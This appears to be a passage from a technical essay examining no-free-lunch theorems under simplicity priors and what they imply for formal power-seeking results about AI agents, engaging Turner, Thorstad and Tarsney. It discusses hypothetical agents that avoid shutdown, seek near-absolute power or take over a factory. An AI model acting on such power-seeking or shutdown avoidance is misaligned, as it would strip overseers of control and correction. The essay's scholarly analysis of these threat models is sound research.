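
### When exactly the theorem holds

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) proved that if all functions in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, and Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions...*, independently extended this to arbitrary probabilities. The result holds exactly when all members of an orbit have the same probability. Different orbits can have different probabilities,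 so a prior could favour 000 over 100 and the theorem would still hold.

The condition is necessary because two algorithms can have different expected scores if f and its permuted variant g have different probabilities. One algorithm reads the inputs in a fixed order, and the other reads them in the permuted order, so the second reads the same sequence of values on g that the first reads on f. An algorithm scores 1 if it reads that sequence and 0 otherwise. The first algorithm's expected score is therefore the probability of f, and the second's is the probability of g.

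This performance measure is contrived, but the two algorithms can also differ on ordinary measures. If 100 has probability 1/2 and 010 and 001 have 1/4 each, the fixed order needs 1.75 evaluations on average and the adaptive algorithm needs 2.

Igel and Toussaint argue that the condition almost never holds in practice. Of the 255 non-empty sets of functions in the tiny example, only 15 are closed under permutation. With five inputs, only 63 of about 4.3 billion are. They add that a randomly chosen probability distribution meets the condition with probability zero. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) rejects this argument because real problems aren't a random draw from all possible sets or distributions. We don't need the argument for a simplicity prior, because we can check directly whether the prior meets the condition.

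### Why a simplicity prior breaks the equality

Streeter's proof compares the complexity of a function h with the size of its orbit. If h has a k-bit program, its weight is at least 2^−k. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most 2^k functions can have that much weight. If the orbit of h has more than 2^k members, they can't all have the same weight as h, so the no-free-lunch theorem fails.

If h is defined on 1,024 inputs and is 1 on the even-numbered ones and 0 on the rest, its orbit has more than 2^1,018 members. A program for h of 1,018 bits or fewer is therefore enough to break the equality, and on an ordinary machine h has a much shorter program. The argument is weaker for small orbits. A function that is 1 at a single input has an orbit of only 1,024 members, so it would need a program shorter than 10 bits.

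Streeter also considers replacing the prior with a cutoff that gives equal weight to every function with a program of at most k bits and none to the rest. If inputs are 32 bytes long and values are one byte, the theorem fails for every cutoff between the length of a simple hashing function, perhaps tens of bytes, and about 9 × 10^77 bits. It fails because these cutoffs include the hashing function but exclude some of its permuted variants.

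Everitt and colleagues use the prior that takes the inputs and possible values as given, and prove that the equality fails for any large enough set of inputs. Their proof uses needle functions, which are 1 at one input and 0 everywhere else. The needle function for the first input has a program of some fixed length, however many inputs there are. But by Kraft's inequality, at most n/2 of the n needle functions on n inputs can have programs of log₂ n − 1 bits or fewer. So once log₂ n − 1 exceeds that fixed length, some needle function is more complex than the one for the first input. If the fixed length is 30 bits, about two billion inputs are enough.

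The words "sufficiently large" are needed because the no-free-lunch theorem can still hold when there are few inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity in some description language. In the three-input example, we can build a universal machine with two rules. If the program is a 0 followed by three bits, the machine prints those bits as the function's values. If it is a 1 followed by p, the machine runs p on an ordinary universal machine. The shortest programs for all eight functions are then four bits long, assuming that the ordinary machine has none shorter than three bits, and the no-free-lunch theorem holds exactly. No universal machine can do this for every number of inputs.

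### How large the advantage can be

Streeter's proof breaks the equality, but Streeter acknowledges that it doesn't show that any algorithm outperforms random search, or that the difference appears on a measure anyone would normally use.

Everitt and colleagues fill part of this gap by proving that algorithms also differ in the number of evaluations they need to find the maximum. In their proof, two algorithms start by searching every input except the first and a few whose positions have no short description. If they find only zeros, one algorithm checks the first input and then one of the hard-to-describe inputs, while the other checks these two in the opposite order. The probability that the maximum is at the first input stays above a fixed constant, because that needle function has a short program. The probability that it is at the other input shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs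 grows, because any function with its maximum there must be complex enough to specify that position. The algorithm that checks the first input earlier therefore does better, but in this construction it saves at most one evaluation, after both have searched nearly everything.

The advantage also has a proven upper limit. The simplicity prior gives each of the n needle functions at least c/n of the weight, where the constant c depends only on the machine. If all needle functions were equally likely, any algorithm would need (n + 1)/2 evaluations on average, so under the simplicity prior every algorithm needs at least c × (n + 1)/2 on average. This holds even for search strategies that no program can compute, including the best strategy for this prior.

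Checking inputs in random order takes at most (n + 1)/2 evaluations on average for any function, so no strategy can be more than 1/c times as fast as random search. If c is 2^−20, this limit still allows a strategy to be about a million times as fast.

Suppose again, as in the earlier example with 1,024 states, that the machine's name for the first state is one bit long, its names for the others are 11 bits long, and the programs for the needle functions differ only in this name. An algorithm that checks the first state first needs about 257 evaluations on average, while one that checks it last needs about 768. With equal weights, both would need 512.5. The order of search makes a threefold difference under this prior, but even the faster algorithm's average grows in proportion to the number of states, because the 1,023 others still share about half the weight. With about a million states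 and 21-bit names for all but the first, it needs about 262,000 evaluations.

For computable algorithms, Everitt and colleagues have a second proof that uses brute force, like Turner's first argument. A program can simulate an algorithm on every possible function and print the one on which it does worst. The program has to contain the algorithm's code, but the program's length doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The worst function therefore keeps at least a fixed share of the weight, and the expected number of evaluations again grows in proportion to n. Unlike Turner's search, this one doesn't need a description of an environment, because the prior already supplies the inputs and values and there are no transitions.

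This bound is also very loose. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with a 100-bit description, for which the constant is around 2^−100. The bound then guarantees less than one evaluation unless there are more than about 10^30 inputs.

### Prediction gains more than search

A simplicity prior helps more when the task is to predict values. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study algorithms that see the labels of some inputs, each 0 or 1, and guess the rest. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average. Under a simplicity prior, an algorithm can do better by guessing 1 whenever all the labels it has seen are 1, provided there are enough inputs and only a fixed number are unseen.

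Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and study an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the data. The algorithm does well on structured problems if the training examples are well spread out. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings and the label is the first bit. If the algorithm sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent function is probably 0 everywhere, which would get the other eight labels wrong.

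Needle functions, which are zero everywhere except at one input, show why search is harder than prediction. They are all fairly simple, since describing one takes little more than the position of its needle, but observing a zero at one input gives almost no information about where the needle is. Guessing "0" at every unseen input would almost always be correct, but it wouldn't help find the maximum. Everitt and colleagues conclude that low complexity isn't enough to make a function easy to optimise.

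### How far the comparison with power-seeking goes

A simplicity prior gives every member of an orbit at least some fraction of an equal share of that orbit's weight. Because of this, the whole-orbit bound on power-seeking rewards and the bound on search time for needle functions both still hold.

A single permutation also gives a search result very close to the bounded-odds claim. Let φ reverse the order of the inputs, so that reading f from last to first produces the same sequence as reading φ·f from first to last. The weights of f and φ·f differ by a factor of at most 2^k, where k is again the number of bits needed to describe and apply φ. The expected numbers of evaluations for the two orders therefore also differ by a factor of at most 2^k, whereas under a uniform prior they would be equal. This factor doesn't grow with the number of inputs, because "reverse the list" is a short description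 however long the list is.

But the no-free-lunch theorem is an equality between algorithms, while the power-seeking theorems give an inequality between the numbers of rewards for which each of two actions is better. Any difference in weight within an orbit breaks the equality on some performance measure, but an inequality can still hold under unequal weights, or even become stronger. Let the three inputs of the tiny example be candy, chocolate and the hug, and consider the three rewards that assign 1 to one of them and 0 to the others. Waiting is best for the chocolate and hug rewards, which have two thirds of the total weight when the weights are equal. If the hug reward has weight 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, waiting is best for three quarters of the weight. If the candy reward has weight 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, waiting is best for only 0.4. The no-free-lunch theorem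 fails under both of these unequal weightings.

The no-free-lunch equality holds exactly when the prior gives equal weight within each orbit, so under a simplicity prior it fails on every universal machine once there are enough inputs. The majority claim can hold even with unequal weights, because power-seeking rewards outweigh non-power-seeking ones whenever each non-power-seeking reward R has no more weight than its partner φ·R. That claim is false on some machines and could be true on others. Showing that a simplicity prior treats permuted variants unequally therefore refutes the no-free-lunch equality, but it doesn't show that the prior favours closing options.

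The two theorems also differ in who lacks information about the function. A search algorithm starts without full information about f, and its performance depends on how well it chooses inputs before it finds the maximum. Turner and colleagues' optimal agent acts as if it had full information about its reward function and environment, so it has nothing to search for, and the uncertainty is about which reward function it has. So even if one search algorithm outperforms another, that doesn't determine which action is optimal for the reward functions that hold most of the prior's probability.

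## Whether permuted goals say anything about the goals agents have

The bounds on power-seeking compare a reward function with its permuted variants, but an agent acts only on the one set of values it has. Thorstad therefore calls facts about the variants "motivationally inert", meaning that they are little help in predicting what the agent will do.

### The agent that prefers shutdown

Thorstad's eight-state agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It shuts down because it values shutdown most, but swapping two of its values can make it enter either room instead. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room the agent can stay in either of these two states, but in the left room it can stay in only one and visit the other every second step. Permuting the agent's values across the eight states gives an orbit of 1,680 reward functions. Under average reward, shutting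 down is strictly best for 321 of them, entering a room is strictly better for 1,210, and the other 149 are ties.

In the earlier paper on what power-seeking theorems do not show, Thorstad asks what we could learn from a figure like 1,210. The agent learns nothing from the figure, because it maximises expected reward given its own beliefs, which already include any uncertainty about the reward. An outside observer could read the figure as a claim about luck, that the designers or the environment could easily have been different and the agent would then have had one of the permuted sets of values. If so, we should expect many agents from similar training to avoid shutdown.

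Thorstad objects that the theorems don't model how agents acquire values, so they can't show that an agent could easily have had the permuted values. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rob her, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 means that 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, up from one of two, but this hardly raises the chance that Thorstad would have become a criminal.

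The comparison depends on how well artificial agents learn values. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training were quite imperfect. But an agent can understand why something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. The earlier paper accepts that someone could argue that artificial agents have this gap between understanding and motivation, but insists that the argument has to be made.

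### How close is a permuted goal?

A simplicity prior gives "could easily have been otherwise" an exact meaning. If a usable permutation φ adds at most k bits, then φ·R has at least 2^−k times the weight of R. In the eight-state example, specifying an arbitrary permutation takes 15.3 bits before overhead, about three times as many as a swap, and the gap widens as we add states. So only a few variants in the orbit are close to R. The argument from luck requires just one close variant that favours staying on, so it doesn't depend on what most of the orbit favours.

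Part of Thorstad's objection also holds under this weighting. With two outcomes, there is only one possible swap, so specifying which one to make takes no bits. With four, helping can be swapped with any of three crimes, and specifying which one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Each swap then guarantees a third as much weight as the single swap did, and all three together guarantee exactly the same amount. Raising the ratio of crimes to helping from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1 therefore doesn't raise the guarantee, for the same reason that combining many permutations couldn't improve the bound beyond a fixed limit. This is an inference from the bounds, not an argument that Thorstad makes, but it supports Thorstad's view that the number of bad options matters little by itself.

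This is only a partial concession, because the guarantee is a lower bound. If the prior gives every outcome a name of the same length, rewards that single out one outcome all have equal weight, and each extra crime does increase the share of rewards that favor a crime. Thorstad could answer that this prior is wrong about people.

A deeper problem is that a short description may be the wrong measure of closeness. "Swap helping with robbing" is a very short instruction, yet most people's values are far from the swapped ones. One reason could be that people learn from evidence. Suppose an agent starts with a simplicity prior over possible goals, and each training example is twice as probable under R as under φ·R. If k is 20, the guaranteed minimum weight of φ·R starts at about one millionth of R's weight and falls to about one trillionth after 20 examples.

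The examples only have this effect if they involve the states that φ swaps. If neither shutdown nor the state it is swapped with appears in training, R and φ·R fit the examples equally well and their relative weights don't change. Thorstad discusses a real case in which training left a goal underdetermined. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys themselves, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of environments. That seems reasonable for keys and chests, but it is less clear for situations that are hard to include in training, such as a real opportunity to prevent shutdown. The permutation bound is most relevant to those situations, although it is no stronger there than elsewhere.

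### Dreamland

Another of Thorstad's cases against counting replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can go from any state to any other in one step. Its states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in each room, so the theorems now favour entering Dreamland at every discount rate. In the eight-state example, three dream states are enough. With 1,000 dream states and a different reward for every state, entering Dreamland is best in more than 99% of the orbit under average reward.

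Someone who relies on the theorems could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and count sheep, but then we could easily fix the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely, which also relied on counting states.

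Simplicity weighting makes this reply more precise, though this is again an inference and not Thorstad's own argument. Any reward function on the original eight states can be extended by giving every dream state the value that shutdown had. If a single label marks all of Dreamland, the new reward function takes only a few more bits to describe, leaving aside the bits for the number of states. The agent makes the same choice as before, since Dreamland is worth the same as shutdown was. So the rewards that favour a room keep at least a fixed fraction of their original weight, however large Dreamland becomes. In the unweighted count, their share is at most 4 in 1,004 with 1,000 dream states, and it keeps falling as more are added.

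The same reasoning applies to large regions that aren't harmless. Suppose there are a million states in which an agent has taken control of a factory, differing only in where the boxes are. If we count states, each one is a separate reason to take over the factory. But a simple reward function may well ignore the boxes, and then the million states matter no more than one would.

### Comparing power-seeking with aligned goals

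In 2021, a commenter tried to draw a practical conclusion from Turner's bound, arguing that power-seeking rewards should be simpler than aligned ones. Turner objected that the simplest reward function probably makes the options tie, and the commenter agreed that the argument has to start from the simplest one that doesn't.

That repair still needs a proof that every aligned reward is complex. We can prove that a power-seeking reward is simple by writing a short program for it, such as "1 for the hug, 0 elsewhere", without using a permutation. Proving that every aligned reward is complex is much harder, because there may be a short program that nobody has thought of. The complexity of an aligned reward also depends on what the prior takes as given. A program that starts from nothing would have to specify human beings and their wishes in full, while one that can read a detailed model of the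 world might only need to point to the people in it and what they want. Nobody knows how long that pointer would be.

The argument also compares single reward functions when it should compare total weights. For example, if one power-seeking reward is 5 bits simpler than each of 100 equally complex aligned rewards, the aligned rewards together still have about three times its weight. There may be many more power-seeking rewards too, so we would need to estimate both totals.

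More basically, the two classes overlap, because an aligned goal can also favour keeping options open. A robot that wants only to help its owner has a good reason not to drive down the stairs, since it couldn't help if it broke. Thorstad argues more generally that the theorems are compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner likewise wrote in 2021 that getting from power-seeking to *misaligned* power-seeking takes more work. So the commenter would have to compare aligned rewards with those that favour power in harmful ways, but permuting states doesn't distinguish harmful power-seeking from the harmless kind.

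### Does training produce simple goals?

So far we have assumed a simplicity prior. It entered this debate partly through a critic who told Turner that a uniform distribution over all possible rewards seemed irrelevant, and that rewards with shorter descriptions should get more credence. Turner replied that the definitions work with any distribution, so they can be used to measure how much instrumental convergence (the tendency of different goals to favour the same means) there is under a simplicity prior. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the goals of actual systems follow such a prior.

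Shah gave one reason to think agents' goals might be fairly simple. If an agent explicitly represents its utility function, the function has to fit inside the agent. Shah expected such an agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because simple utility functions seem especially likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour.

How much this rules out depends on the size of the environment. With 1,000 states and 8 bits per reward, a list of all the rewards takes one kilobyte, so an agent can store any reward function, with or without a pattern. With 2^300 states, no physical memory could hold the list, so the agent has to use some kind of formula or network. This limits how complex the reward function can be, but the limit is a much weaker constraint than a simplicity prior. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters could represent functions of up to 16 billion bits, and the memory limit doesn't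 make a 100-bit function a thousand times more likely than a 110-bit one, as a simplicity prior could. Also, goal-directed behaviour, which was Shah's subject, doesn't have to be power-seeking.

Training does push networks towards some kinds of simplicity. *Cataloguing priors in theory and practice* describes how developers often add a penalty for large or numerous weights, which favours models that are simple by that measure. This measure can disagree with description length. Under one common penalty, the sum of the squared weights, a million weights of 0.001, each with a random sign, have a penalty of 1 but take about a million bits to describe, while a single weight of 10 has a penalty of 100 and a very short description. The same article adds that simplicity isn't enough to identify the objectives behind a person's behaviour, because people don't seem to value the simplest thing that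 would explain what they do. That would make human goals at least one case of learned goals that aren't as simple as they could be.

### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the 2021 argument, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected the argument to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understood what reward does in practice. He objected mainly that the argument treats reward functions as goals, and also that it assumes optimal policies, which real systems don't have.

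In many reinforcement learning methods, the network acts and receives a numerical reward, which the algorithm uses to adjust the parameters so that the same actions become more or less likely. A reward of 2 produces twice the adjustment that a reward of 1 would, other things being equal, so Turner compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. Any goals the trained network has are the product of these accumulated adjustments, which don't copy R into the network. By 2024 Turner no longer endorsed the original piece but still considered its technical explanations correct.

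If Turner is right about this, a simplicity prior over reward functions is a prior over the wrong thing. K(R) is the complexity of the training signal, and the goal that training produces could be much simpler or much more complicated. For the permutation bound to apply to learned goals, we would need either a simplicity prior over the goals themselves or a guarantee that swapping two rewards in training swaps the corresponding values in the trained agent. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli speculated about something close to this guarantee, suggesting that different reward settings would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they had proved and needs its own argument.

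The prior isn't an obvious fit for the reward functions that people write, either. Designers may well write short programs, but they don't choose them at random. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward, although they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

My own reading of the dispute would be worth little here without evidence about trained systems, and neither side's formal results supply any.

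### Choices that need no permutation

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from ignorance about an agent's goals. He assumes that the distribution over utility functions is permutation-invariant, gives positive probability to every set of utility functions with non-zero volume, and gives zero probability to constant functions.

A simplicity prior also violates these two assumptions. It gives all its weight to computable functions, which together have zero volume, and it gives a lot of weight to constant functions. Tarsney excludes constant functions because a system that values everything equally has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. We could exclude them from a simplicity prior for the same reason. In the earlier example where k was 5 and ties had 90% of the weight, excluding them would raise the guaranteed share of power-seeking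 rewards from 0.3% to 3% if all the ties were constant.

One of Tarsney's results survives without any symmetry between goals. Suppose one action leaves open every lottery (every probability distribution over outcomes) that the other action does, and some more besides. An agent that maximises expected utility can never do worse with the larger set. Some utility functions make it strictly better, and so do all those close enough to them. Some of these have rational values, so a simplicity prior gives them weight. An agent that breaks ties with a fair coin therefore picks the larger set more than half the time. This is true on every universal machine, even a rigged one, because no goal ever has to trade places with another. (The majority claim can still fail here, since it doesn't split ties by coin flip, and ties may have most of the weight.)

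Survival might be a choice of this kind. If an agent can stay alive, do nothing, and still get whatever would have happened after its death, staying alive closes off no options. But the agent in Thorstad's example values the shutdown state itself and can't reach it from either room, so entering a room closes off an option. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and that actions with strictly more options are rare.

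When neither set of options includes the other, even complete symmetry between outcomes may not settle which set an agent will prefer. Tarsney gives an example that works with three or more outcomes, and the version here has ten. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers to rule out the bad one, because that gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers to boost the good one, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which action agents tend to prefer therefore depends on whether they tend to be easy to please, like the first agent, or hard to please, like the second, and permuting the outcomes never turns one kind of agent into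 the other.

Under a simplicity prior, neither kind can outweigh the other by more than a fixed factor, because replacing R with 1 − R turns one kind into the other and takes a fixed number of bits. But this doesn't determine which kind has more weight.

Tarsney thinks the results are more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every option the agent could have otherwise, so no utility function, simple or not, makes having it worse than lacking it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The downsides and risks of getting such power can still outweigh the benefit, particularly if the agent expects a good outcome anyway. Tarsney expects the results to be relatively uninformative about what agents will do in a world where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute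 power.

To estimate how often an agent would take such a risk, we would need to know the distribution of its goals and how bad failure would be. Tarsney specifies neither, and does not argue that the goals of real artificial agents will be random or nearly random. Such agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.
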